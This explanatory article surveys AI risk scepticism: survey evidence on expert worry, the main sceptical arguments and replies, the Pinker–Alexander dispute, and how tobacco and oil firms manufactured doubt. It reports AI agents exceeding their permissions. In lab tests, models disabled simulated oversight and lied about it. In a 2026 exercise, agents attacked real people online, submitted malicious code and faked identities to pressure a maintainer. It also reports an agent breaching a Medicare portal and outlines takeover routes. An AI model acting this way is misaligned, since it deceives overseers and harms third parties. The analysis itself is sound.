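# Engaging sceptics of AI risk and the costs of dismissing recognised hazards

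## What AI risk scepticism is and which hazards it concerns

AI risk scepticism is doubt that artificial intelligence (AI) is as dangerous as some people warn. A sceptic thinks that a claimed danger is unlikely, small, distant or badly argued for. The disputed dangers range from fraud with cloned voices to human extinction, and a person can accept some while doubting others.

The argument is older than today's AI systems, but it intensified in May 2023, when many leading AI scientists signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Other researchers with comparable credentials think extinction from AI is implausible. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) examines this disagreement through a survey of 111 AI experts.

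Either side could be making a serious mistake. The result is a missed warning if a hazard is real and nobody acts on it in time, or a false alarm if people act on or fear a hazard that proves absent or much smaller than claimed.

### The main terms

A hazard is something that can cause harm, whatever the chance that it does. Software that can now imitate a particular person's voice is one example. Risk combines the chance of a harm with its size. For a given family, the risk from voice cloning is the likelihood that a caller with a cloned voice fools them, together with the money they would lose.

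Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe AI-assisted scams as well documented but acknowledge that systematic data on how common and severe they are remain limited. With data this limited, someone who doubts that total losses are large is a reasonable sceptic. Minimisation means admitting a hazard while understating its likelihood, size or urgency. A vendor would be minimising if it admitted the fraud but called it a handful of pranks while its own complaint files listed thousands of victims. Denial means rejecting a hazard despite strong evidence for it, as when somebody insists that no criminal has ever used AI to deceive a victim.

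Whether a doubt counts as scepticism or denial depends on the evidence available at the time. Doubting that software could pass for a relative on the telephone was reasonable in 2015 but is not in 2026.

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. Many catastrophes fall far short of this.

### How strong the evidence is for each hazard

Bengio and colleagues wrote their review under a mandate from the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, with guidance from more than 100 experts. They call the evidence uneven. Some of it concerns harms that have already happened, some concerns dangerous behaviour that testers have observed, and the rest consists of forecasts.

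People have already used AI for scams, blackmail and making intimate images of others without their consent. Criminal groups and attackers with ties to states also use it in cyberattacks. Researchers have begun to measure a few less visible harms. In one clinical study, doctors' ability to detect tumours unaided was about 6% lower after several months of AI-assisted diagnosis. It is still reasonable to doubt claims of mass unemployment, because early national studies from Denmark and the United States show no effect of AI on overall employment, although other research finds declining employment among young workers in the most exposed occupations.

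The first evidence of dangerous behaviour came from laboratories. Researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", and some models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done. A sceptic can fairly object that the experimenters created the situation, and Bengio and colleagues add that models that behave this way in experiments typically fail in basic ways or get caught.

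That objection became harder to defend after the events described in *Incident Report* (2026) by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In July 2026, AISI staff ran a hacking exercise 122 times across seven models. In 10 runs, an AI agent (a model that works through many steps by itself) took unauthorised action on the open internet against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's model Mythos 5. In the most serious sequence, the agent submitted malicious code to a real software project and created false identities to press the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting real-world harm.

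The conditions were unusual because AISI had left internet access on and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the task look impossible to solve within its rules. But some agents behaved this way with adequate instructions, and nobody had told them to deceive anyone. When AISI published the report, it could not yet say how far the agent had treated its targets as fictional. In September, AISI (2026) reported that in simulations OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised attacks on the software supply chain more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

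Anthropic has described four other incidents in which its models took part in hacking tests described as simulations without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the real internet. The company used its own model to review 9.2 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. These are rare events in permissive tests. They show that the behaviour can happen, but its frequency in ordinary use is unknown.

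Loss of control is a forecast hazard, which Bengio and colleagues define as scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. They argue that it would require three conditions at once: systems capable of undermining control, a propensity to use that capability, and a deployment that gives them the opportunity. The July incident provides only partial evidence on these conditions. No agent tried to break out of AISI's secure environment, and ordinary human caution was enough to stop the attack. Bengio and colleagues judged that existing systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control, but they drew on evidence from before December 2025. AISI has since reported that the length of the hacking tasks models can complete alone doubles every few months, and that recent models have exceeded the earlier trend.

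Nearly everyone recognises the harms that have already happened. In *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), AI researchers chose the same three leading harms as the British public had in an earlier official survey: disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime. Dangerous behaviour in tests is recognised by the government institute that observed it and by at least one developer whose models produced it.

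Loss of control is less firmly recognised as a hazard. Bengio and colleagues treat it as a possibility that may need substantial preparation, and the signatories of the 2023 statement go further, but neither position establishes how likely it is. The international report does not commit any government to its findings, because the experts whom governments nominated gave only technical feedback. Its contributors came from more than one side of the debate and included Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that AI is best understood as a "normal" technology.

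### Two attempts to classify the doubters

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who works on AI safety, published what he believed to be the first taxonomy of objections to AI risk. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, begins with the people who object:

- people outside the field of AI safety who comment on it anyway
- AI researchers whose expertise lies elsewhere in AI ("wrong experts")
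- members of sceptics' organisations, who question things by profession
- commentators who have not read the literature
- critics who have met only weak versions of the argument
- people whose income, career or reputation depends on AI development

He compares the people with a financial stake to the tobacco companies that assured the public for years that cigarettes were safe. A separate list groups the objections under six headings: priorities, technical matters, AI safety, ethics, bias and miscellaneous. They range from "too far" in the future to "we can always just turn it off".

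Yampolskiy distinguishes scepticism from denial by whether the AI system already exists. He calls denying risk from existing systems "pure denialism". He counts it as scepticism to doubt the risk from future superintelligent systems, which would far exceed human ability, because the evidence is weaker and nobody can test a machine that hasn't been built. He also uses the term "AI safety skeptic" for someone who accepts the danger but doubts that anyone can make advanced AI safe.

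*AI Risk Skepticism*, a survey by Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), distinguishes denialists, who dismiss the idea that AI poses any danger, from sceptics, who accept that AI can do harm but question how much and want more research.

The two rules can give different answers. A researcher who campaigns against biased hiring software but thinks superintelligence impossible is a sceptic by the 2021 rule, since her doubt concerns systems that do not exist. The 2023 rule is ambiguous about her, because she accepts that AI does harm but dismisses one danger outright. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy also treat the belief that AI's benefits far outweigh its risks as a mark of a denialist, which seems a poor test. O'Donovan and colleagues found that 87% of AI researchers think the benefits outweigh or at least balance the risks. That is a milder claim, but it shows that a favourable view is common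 among people who also worry about fraud and disinformation.

A deeper objection is that both surveys treat a disputed forecast as settled science. Yampolskiy adapted his definition of AI risk denial from wording about climate change denial, so it covers doubt that contradicts "the scientific consensus on AI risk". The climate consensus is about measured warming, whereas for AI he points to open letters and industry coalitions. In one place he attributes the consensus to "the AI Safety community", which people presumably join because they are already worried. Five years later, Bengio and colleagues still report that expert opinion on loss of control "varies greatly".

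In 2009 a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) reviewed the idea that machines might design ever more intelligent machines. The panel was sceptical of that prospect and of any large-scale loss of control. Yampolskiy mentions the panel directly after introducing "AI Risk Deniers", though one could as easily have called its view the consensus of its day.

Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy are more open about their method. They sort sceptical arguments "by the type of mistaken thinking involved", under headings such as "Crux of Time Illusion", which leaves no category for a sceptical argument that turns out to be right.

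Some of the classification holds up. The consensus Yampolskiy claims includes the modest view that safety research deserves resources, and many doubters would agree with that. Conflicts of interest are real, and his complaint about "wrong experts" has some support. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* found that the experts least familiar with AI safety ideas were also the least concerned about catastrophe. The sample was small, though, and familiarity may result from concern as much as cause it, since people who find the danger plausible have more reason to study it.

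### What AI researchers expect

The best-known figures come from AI Impacts, which has surveyed AI researchers repeatedly since 2016. In 2023 it wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading venues, and 2,778 answered. It asked them how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). A mean that far above the median implies that a minority gave very high numbers. Estimates also vary greatly with who answers. The same paper reports that before a public event on the subject at Harvard, the median audience member put the chance between 40% and 60%.

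Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, declined to take part in the AI Impacts survey after reading its questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objected that many questions came "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some required respondents to assume that someone will eventually build a machine able to outperform humans at every task, which not every researcher takes as given. He argued that almost any result based on that assumption could be used to support an alarming conclusion. He also doubted that most respondents analyse the risks carefully before answering. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher, took part but later regretted it because the questions did not specify a mechanism by which extinction would happen.

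Katja Grace, who leads the survey, answers several criticisms in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The invitation did not mention risk, and about 95% of those who started the survey finished it, so unconcerned people did not drop out in large numbers. Respondents who had given little or no thought to the social impact of such machines had the same 5% median as everyone else, which is good evidence that the figure was not produced by people already committed to worrying about AI. Dietterich's premise affects only some of the questions. None of the three extinction questions that Grace reprints includes an instruction to assume that machines will outperform humans at everything.

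His doubt about the quality of the answers is harder to meet, and Grace largely grants it. She accepts that the forecasts are inconsistent across different wordings and that it is unclear how much of the 5% refers to literal extinction. She also cites a 2023 study by Karger and colleagues in which one group, after seeing examples of very rare events such as death by lightning, gave extinction probabilities nearly six orders of magnitude lower. Grace thinks that effect may not hold up. Still, the 5% is better evidence that researchers do not rule extinction out than it is of the actual chance. (Forecasting tournaments, which make participants argue for their numbers, are one attempt to do better.)

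To avoid relying on probabilities, O'Donovan and colleagues asked AI researchers an open question in mid-2024, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and coded 3,718 replies. Malicious use was the most common worry, at 10.6%, followed by misuse, misinformation and jobs. Existential risk accounted for 3.4%, which they offer as a corrective to the attention it gets. This figure is compatible with the AI Impacts median, because someone can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry most about fraud. It also depends on how the replies were coded, since another 4.0% named alignment and control, which a safety researcher might well count as existential risk.

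Worry also varied with beliefs about where the technology is going. Some 51% of respondents agreed that artificial general intelligence is inevitable and 24% disagreed. Among those who thought it inevitable, 5% were worried about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who did not. Grace has her own criticisms of this survey. O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, but that counts everyone who opened the survey. The 4,260 responses they analysed came from about 4% of the people they invited, compared with 15% for AI Impacts.

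A more recent study reports higher probabilities, but for less severe harm. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) questioned 272 experts over three rounds in late 2025, showing them one another's reasoning between rounds. The panel gave 18 of 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years if organisations and governments carry on as they are. In the table of the most severe risks, AI systems with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design, had the highest probability, at 21.5%. "Catastrophic" could mean more than a million deaths or a financial loss above $100 billion, both far short of extinction. Saeri and colleagues caution that the percentages summarise belief and are not calibrated frequencies, and that small changes to the definitions could move individual risks across the 10% line.

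## The main sceptical arguments and the replies to them

Members of the public raise many of the same objections to extinction warnings as academics and columnists do. In 2023, researchers surveyed 1,101 Americans online about an extinction warning that AI scientists had just signed, and the 342 who disagreed with it wrote down why. About 36% of them said other problems mattered more, often citing climate change. About 23% did not believe that AI would cause extinction, 22% thought AI was not a threat yet, and 9% trusted that people would keep control of it. Only 3% dismissed the idea as science fiction.

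The statement's wording probably encouraged the most common answer. A person can reject the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war while still wanting governments to act on AI. People also don't always know why they disagree with something, so some of the comments may be justifications they thought of afterwards. These were minority views. In an earlier survey, 59% of Americans agreed with the same statement and 26% disagreed.

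### Advanced AI is far off

The case for waiting goes roughly like this:

1. Nobody knows how to build an AI system that could escape human control, or one that could design such a system.
2. Nothing suggests that anyone is about to find out.
3. Work on a machine of unknown design is mostly wasted, and known problems need the effort.

So the danger can wait. Newport, in *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, promises to worry about Tyrannosaurus paddocks once somebody shows that cloning dinosaurs is close. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* makes a similar point against a proposed treaty: nobody can ban something that doesn't exist. (Governments sometimes do. Many have banned the cloning of human beings, although nobody has cloned one.)

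Doubt about when superintelligence will arrive can also count against AI companies. *What Good is Superintelligent AI?* (2025) considers the claim that the world should accept more harm now, such as faster climate change, because superintelligence will later repair it. It argues that there is too little reason to think superintelligence is close enough to justify the gamble.

The claim that nothing suggests rapid progress has become harder to defend. When Newport wrote, the best coding models seemed to struggle with anything beyond simple demonstrations. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) points out that by October 2026 an internal OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. AISI has also found that models complete increasingly long hacking tasks on their own. But in mathematics and hacking,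 a model can often check whether its answer works, so success there doesn't show that it could outmanoeuvre governments. A sceptic can reasonably think that ability is decades away.

Even a distant danger may need attention now, because preparations may take a long time and a clear warning may not come first. Many of the survey respondents who wrote that AI was "not yet" a threat seem to have assumed that there would be a clear warning and enough time to prepare.

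### AI is a "normal technology"

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, made a more developed case for gradual change in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They do not mean that AI is unimportant, since one of their comparisons is with electricity. Their reasoning is roughly this:

1. AI changes the world when people use it, and progress in the laboratory is only the beginning of that process.
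2. Organisations adopt a technology only as fast as they can redesign work around it, test it and settle who is liable when it fails.
3. Better models do little to speed this up, especially where mistakes can kill.

"AI as Normal Technology" concludes that AI will take decades to transform the economy and that society can manage its dangers with familiar tools, such as audits, monitoring and limits on what a system may access. Its precedent is electric power, which brought factories large gains only after owners had rebuilt their plants and reorganised the work.

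This is a good argument against forecasts of overnight economic change, and it fits the early employment studies from Denmark and the United States. It is weaker against concerns about accidents and misuse, because a dangerous system can do harm before cautious organisations adopt it. The people AI agents targeted during AISI's July 2026 exercise had never chosen to use them. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that the test was unusually permissive and that a software maintainer's ordinary caution stopped the worst attack, which is roughly how they expect safety to work. But one maintainer's refusal is little evidence of how well such defences would work against more capable systems or many attacks at once.

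Some people who doubt that AI will cause human extinction are still alarmed by it. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of large language models, thinks the literal extinction of humanity very unlikely, but he signed the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. He argued that year that AI does not have to be superintelligent to cause serious trouble, and that mediocre, unreliable systems in wide use are dangerous enough. On his view, slow technical progress offers little comfort, because some of the harm comes from systems that don't work well.

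### Catastrophe needs a long chain of unlikely steps

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, summarise the usual route to an AI takeover:

1. People cannot specify exactly what they want a system to do.
2. Almost any goal gives the system a reason to protect itself and acquire resources.
3. By improving itself, the system rapidly surpasses human intelligence.
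4. It resists when people try to correct it or switch it off.
5. It is by then too capable for them to regain control.

Sceptics argue that a story with this many steps is improbable even if each step sounds plausible. The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), complains of a chain of abstract reasoning with "one dubious assumption after another". The complaint predates ChatGPT. Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), the text of a talk, set out one by one the premises that the philosopher Nick Bostrom needs for his version of the argument for AI risk.

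The arithmetic is sound. If each of five steps has a 50% chance, given that the earlier ones have happened, the whole chain has a chance of about 3%. But at 80% a step the result is 33%, and at 90% it is 59%. The result therefore depends on the probability given to each step, which nobody can measure. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher who takes the danger seriously, multiplied the probabilities of six steps in 2021 and got about 5% for an existential catastrophe by 2070. He later raised this to more than 10%, which most people would not call negligible.

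Swoboda and colleagues describe a separate route to harm, in which people use AI to make biological or chemical weapons. This route requires neither superintelligence nor a machine with goals of its own, so a low estimate of the chance of AI takeover does not reduce the danger from such weapons.

Pinker argues, in a passage quoted in ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?*, that intelligence does not imply a will to power, and that people assume it does because the two traits happen to come together in humans. He adds that a system that pursued one goal while ignoring every other would be "artificially stupid", and that no advanced society would put it in charge. The usual reply is that a machine with no lust for power could still resist being switched off, simply because it has a goal and recognises that it can't achieve the goal once it is off. Laboratory tests in which models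 disabled simulated oversight give this reply some support, though the situation was contrived. It is not yet known whether a carefully trained system used for ordinary work would show the same tendency.

The 2016 talk begins with a useful comparison to the first atomic test. Physicists checked beforehand whether the explosion could set the atmosphere on fire, and they could trust the answer because they understood the laws of nuclear reactions. Nobody has comparable laws for machine intelligence, which counts equally against confident predictions of doom and confident estimates that the risk is tiny.

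### People will have chances to intervene

Many sceptics accept that a dangerous machine is possible but expect humans to stop it. Swoboda and colleagues call this the checkpoints argument. Before a superintelligence could destroy humanity, people would have to build it, hand over the resources it runs on, automate the economy that supplies those resources, let it reach weapons of mass destruction and fail to switch it off. Sceptics argue that people could intervene at each of these points and prevent the catastrophe by making the right decisions. Pinker gives a short version of the argument in *Enlightenment Now*, where he advises "don't build one" about a malevolent and tamperproof Doomsday Computer.

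Swoboda and colleagues think opportunities to intervene after a superintelligence exists are of little use, because such a system could earn money on financial markets, manipulate people, break into military networks and copy itself to other machines before anyone tried to switch it off. They derive these abilities largely from Bostrom's definition, under which a superintelligence greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain. That is a fair reply to sceptics who accept that such a system could exist, but it won't persuade those who don't.

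They find the decision whether to build it more promising, but only if people can recognise that they are about to build something dangerous and can agree not to. Neither is assured. Developers have been surprised by what their models can do, and no leading laboratory joined the pause that the 2023 letter requested. (The Future of Life Institute published that letter, and Risto Uuk, one of the paper's authors, works there.)

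Another gap in the argument is that it shows at most that people could stop the catastrophe, while the dispute is largely about whether they would. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, asked in 2016 whether humans wouldn't notice what was happening and turn the computers off. By 2023 he was calling AI an existential risk, mainly because of malicious use. Pinker's advice not to build such a system still stands, and people who want a treaty to ban superintelligence agree with it.

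A related argument puts the blame on people. Swoboda and colleagues call it the argument from human frailty and set it out in five steps, which reduce to these:

1. AI can threaten humanity's existence only in combination with human failings, such as careless design, reckless use or self-interested regulation.
2. Reducing those failings would therefore reduce the danger.
3. Society has good reasons to reduce them anyway.

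Sceptics therefore see little need to spend significant resources on AI takeover scenarios. AISI's July incident only partly fits their account, since the faulty prompt does not explain all of the agents' misbehaviour.

The argument is weakest in its last step. Good reasons to reduce carelessness are not reasons against studying takeover as well, and people may need to study the extreme cases to learn which kinds of carelessness matter most. Swoboda and colleagues also object that "human failing" can be defined so broadly that it covers every bad outcome. If it includes both careless delegation to machines and poor coordination between researchers who each acted sensibly, then every technological disaster is a human failing and the claim is no guide to what to do. They accept the weaker claim that ordinary measures against human error and misuse would reduce many serious AI risks.

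### Talk of extinction distracts from present harms

The most popular reason for rejecting the 2023 statement, that other problems matter more, resembles the objection that many academic critics make. *Nature*'s editors wrote that year that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive", a line that *Big bang, low bar* quotes in its discussion of their editorial. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the argument from such pieces. Talk of extinction, on this account, has four effects:

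- it increases hype and investment
- it lets technology executives dominate the policy debate while they argue for regulating themselves
- it helps companies turn discussion towards the future
- it leads politicians to legislate for systems that do not yet exist

If it does all this, it distracts from the harm that AI is causing now.

Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence for any of the four. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment boom, and executives have long been prominent in policy debates about their own industries. As for politicians, California's governor signed bills on deepfakes in 2024 and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. The examples are well chosen but few, and even a vetoed bill takes up legislators' time. Swoboda and colleagues concede that some trade-offs are real. For instance, someone worried about bias may want developers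 to clean their training data, which may do nothing to prevent an AI takeover.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested one part of the claim directly. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to human existence. Others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group saw no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real news items in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the writing consistent across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years and how large the impact would be.

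The extinction headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If the headlines also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table shows their effect on those ratings. The p-values are adjusted because Hoes and Gilardi tested many hypotheses at once, and by convention only a value below 0.05 counts as statistically significant.

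| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Effect | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | First | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability (1 to 5) | Third | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability (1 to 10) | Third | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | Second | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | Third | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | Second | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | Third | +0.11 | 0.67 |

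Six of the seven estimates are in the opposite direction to the one the distraction claim implies, though only one of those six is statistically significant. The exception, a drop in the perceived impact of immediate harms, narrowly missed significance in the second experiment and did not recur in the larger third experiment. Participants rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones whichever headlines they read.

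So reading a few alarming headlines doesn't seem to make people care less about bias or lost jobs. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* treats the experiments as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true", but they don't establish that. Participants can rate every danger highly, whereas a foundation that pays for one research project has less money for another, and a parliamentary committee can hold only so many hearings. The experiments did not measure funding, lawmakers' attention or the effect of reading such headlines for years. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes herself says only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

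A more recent version of the argument is about the AI companies' own priorities. After an OpenAI agent breached a Medicare portal, Korman (2026), in *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity*, argued that the real danger from AI is mundane and that the companies' fixation on "a coming machine god" makes it worse. Testing this claim would require knowing how the companies divide their staff and money between ordinary security and more speculative work, which a survey of the public can't show. People who fear loss of control could cite the same breach, though, since an AI agent carried it out.

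### The warnings are industry marketing

Some critics think the warnings are good for business:

1. Many of the most prominent warnings come from people who build AI or used to.
2. A product that might end the world sounds immensely powerful, and its makers can present themselves as the only people able to keep it safe.
3. The companies therefore gain from the warnings whether or not they are true.

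On this view, the public should trust the warnings no more than it trusts advertising. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, describes technology leaders who present godlike AI as inevitable and themselves as humanity's only protection from it. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, applies a similar analysis to the alarm of September 2026, which began when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and accused the company and his previous employer, OpenAI, of "gambling with our lives". Another Anthropic researcher, Evan Hubinger, then put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade above 10%. Ball was dismayed that journalists mostly assumed the technology's makers must know best.

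Having a motive to make a claim does not make the claim false, and the motive is less clear than the argument suggests. Coxon gave up his job. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, left Google in 2023 to speak more freely, and he called Hubinger's estimate "not unreasonable". Swoboda and colleagues add that companies with dangerous products, such as tobacco and energy firms, have usually played down the danger, and that frightening lawmakers is a risky way to avoid regulation. Some of the industry's money and influence is also used to oppose the warnings. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, reports that industry insiders are helping to spread the claim that AI warnings are a paid campaign, while acknowledging that well-funded groups do promote the warnings.

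Ball is right that skill at training models does not make someone a reliable judge of humanity's chances. But he then says the real counter-argument concerns the framing and not the numbers, which leaves the factual question unanswered. Even if the people telling the story are self-interested, that is not evidence about whether an AI system would resist control. Tests by people with no product to sell, such as AISI's, are more useful here.

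### Steven Pinker and Scott Alexander, autumn 2026

Several of these arguments came up in a public dispute between two writers who say they agree on much else. On 20 September 2026 Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog *Astral Codex Ten*, challenged Pinker on social media to a public debate about AI. Pinker declined six days later in an open letter. Alexander responded in October, and Pinker replied at length in November.

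Pinker and Alexander's clearest factual disagreement is about intelligence. Pinker objects to treating it as a single quantity that rises from animals through humans to an all-knowing machine. In the passage Alexander quotes, he describes an intelligent system as a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander replies that he is relying only on the ordinary sense of the word. In that sense, he argues, GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, later models will be more intelligent still, and at some point they will surpass humans.

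Alexander then turns to Pinker's record. In 2022 they had both joined an online discussion of simple mistakes by early models. Marcus had noticed, for example, that the models could not reliably say how many trophies are on a table after someone adds one to two. Alexander expected larger models to stop making such mistakes and Pinker guessed that they wouldn't, but GPT-4 could do the sum. In 2023 Pinker doubted that ChatGPT would "improve exponentially", and Alexander compares this with a chart of the progress since.

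On these predictions Alexander was right and Pinker was wrong. Alexander also has evidence that different abilities tend to go together. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and researchers have found similar patterns in rats and primates. The AI models that translate best also tend to be best at writing sonnets and forecasting political events.

This weakens Pinker's claim that "more intelligent" means little, but his point about knowledge partly holds. A machine that is better than people at every test would still need experiments to learn many things about the world, and experiments take time and equipment. That could slow it down, but it is no reason to expect progress to stop near the human level. Alexander says there is no compelling argument for placing the limit at any particular point, which also means nobody can be sure that it is far above the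 human level.

Pinker and Alexander also disagree about what people will do. According to Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satire that awards points to each man, Pinker sees the machines' dependence on human-made chips and electricity as insurance against an apocalypse, while Alexander expects people to hand that control over. This is the checkpoints argument again, and it depends more on a prediction about human behaviour than on anything technical. In Robbins's summary, both men agree that AI is dangerous and needs regulation.

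Pinker and Alexander also disagree about how to argue. Pinker (2026), in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, calls formal debates "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool", because they reward clever put-downs and depend on who happens to be in the audience. Alexander agrees that debates are bad for finding the truth, but he wanted one so that he could read Pinker's statements back to him in public and make him defend them. He accuses Pinker of making or spreading personal attacks, including that people who fear AI are paranoid and should be laughed out of the room. Pinker denies ever calling Alexander names. He stands by the word "preposterous" for most doom scenarios and says that attacking an idea is different from attacking the person who holds it. That distinction is fair, but it is harder to draw for someone whose life's concern is being called preposterous.

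They also disagree about how much weight to give estimates of the probability of extinction. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, notes that Alexander has put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at between one in five and one in three. Robbins quotes Pinker's description of such figures as "moods with decimal points". This is a serious objection, because nobody will ever be able to check a forecast of extinction that comes true. In the September letter, Pinker proposes betting on predictions that people can verify. Alexander could easily accept that standard, since the predictions he holds against Pinker can be verified too.

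*AI 2027*, a scenario that Alexander co-wrote in 2025, offers more testable predictions. Pinker remarks that *AI 2027* gave 2027 as the most likely year, and that 2027 was then about six weeks away. But in the passage he quotes, the AI does not release its biological weapons until mid-2030, so events in 2027 can test only the earlier parts of the scenario.

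## How organised doubt delayed action on climate change

Critics who call AI warnings marketing suspect an industry of exaggerating the danger of its own product. Tobacco and oil companies did the opposite for decades, playing down dangers that their own scientists had described to them. *The science of spin* uses the term "manufactured doubt" for deliberately misrepresenting knowable facts to promote an agenda, and gives examples from asbestos, opioids and American football. The method usually has four stages:

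1. A company learns, often from its own scientists, that its product may do serious harm.
2. It pays for research and publicity that make the evidence look weaker than it is.
3. It asks governments to wait for proof, and keeps asking as the proof accumulates.
4. Once the evidence is too strong to dispute, it attacks the remedy as too expensive, unfair or useless.

The stages overlap, and a company can go through the last three while honestly unsure. The best evidence of bad faith is a gap between what a company's experts tell its managers and what the company tells everyone else.

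### Tobacco companies develop the method

Two American surgeons linked smoking to lung cancer in 1939, and much stronger studies followed in 1950. In 1953 Claude Teague, a chemist at the cigarette maker R.J. Reynolds, surveyed 78 scientific papers and concluded that the clinical data tended to confirm the link. In January 1954 the big manufacturers placed a joint advertisement in 448 newspapers, in which they told smokers there was no proof and promised to support impartial research.

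According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, the public relations executive John Hill persuaded tobacco companies' chief executives that supporting science would serve them better than shunning it. Together they set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, later the Council for Tobacco Research, which paid scientists and amplified those who doubted the link between smoking and disease. Much of the research it funded was on other subjects, and in a 1989 survey only one in six of its grant holders said their work had anything to do with smoking and health.

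A 1969 tobacco industry memo contained the line "Doubt is our product." The historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway quote it in the Los Angeles Times' *Seeds of doubt against climate science* (2010) and say the strategy helped prevent most regulation of tobacco in the United States until 2009. That is a little too strong, since Congress required health warnings on packets from 1966 and banned cigarette advertising on television and radio from 1971. But the industry's public denials lasted a long time. In 1998, the chairman of Philip Morris was asked whether anyone had died from smoking and said he didn't know. A federal judge later found that the cigarette makers were racketeers and ordered them to publish corrective statements about the hazards, as the Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy* reported.

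### The same people turn to climate

Frederick Seitz, a physicist and former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, worked on both campaigns. He directed R.J. Reynolds's biomedical research programme, and in 1984 he founded the George C. Marshall Institute with two other physicists, Robert Jastrow and William Nierenberg, to defend President Reagan's planned missile shield. They did this partly by exaggerating the Soviet threat. Jastrow published an article in 1987 under the headline "America has Five Years Left!" The Soviet Union collapsed four years later, and the institute turned its attacks on environmentalists, with its founders playing down the danger of climate change.

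According to Oreskes and Conway, the three men then blamed the sun for global warming and volcanoes for the hole in the ozone layer. In 1995 they joined an industry group, the Global Climate Coalition, in accusing the climate scientist Benjamin Santer of "scientific cleansing". They claimed that Santer, who had helped to show that humans were warming the planet, had removed uncertainty from a report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate science. Philip Morris, meanwhile, worked with a public relations firm to create the Advancement of Sound Science Coalition. Its head, Steven Milloy, dismissed research on climate, ozone and pesticides as "junk science", so a campaign that began with cigarettes now cast doubt on the science behind regulation in general.

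Money is only part of the explanation. Oreskes and Conway think Seitz and his colleagues, all committed Cold Warriors, saw environmental rules as creeping government control. They may have believed much of what they said, but campaigners can mislead the public even when they are sincere.

### What ExxonMobil's scientists predicted

In 2015, investigative journalists uncovered memos showing that Exxon's scientists had warned executives about global warming since at least 1977. In 2023, Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes measured how accurate the company's projections had been in *Assessing ExxonMobil’s global warming projections*.

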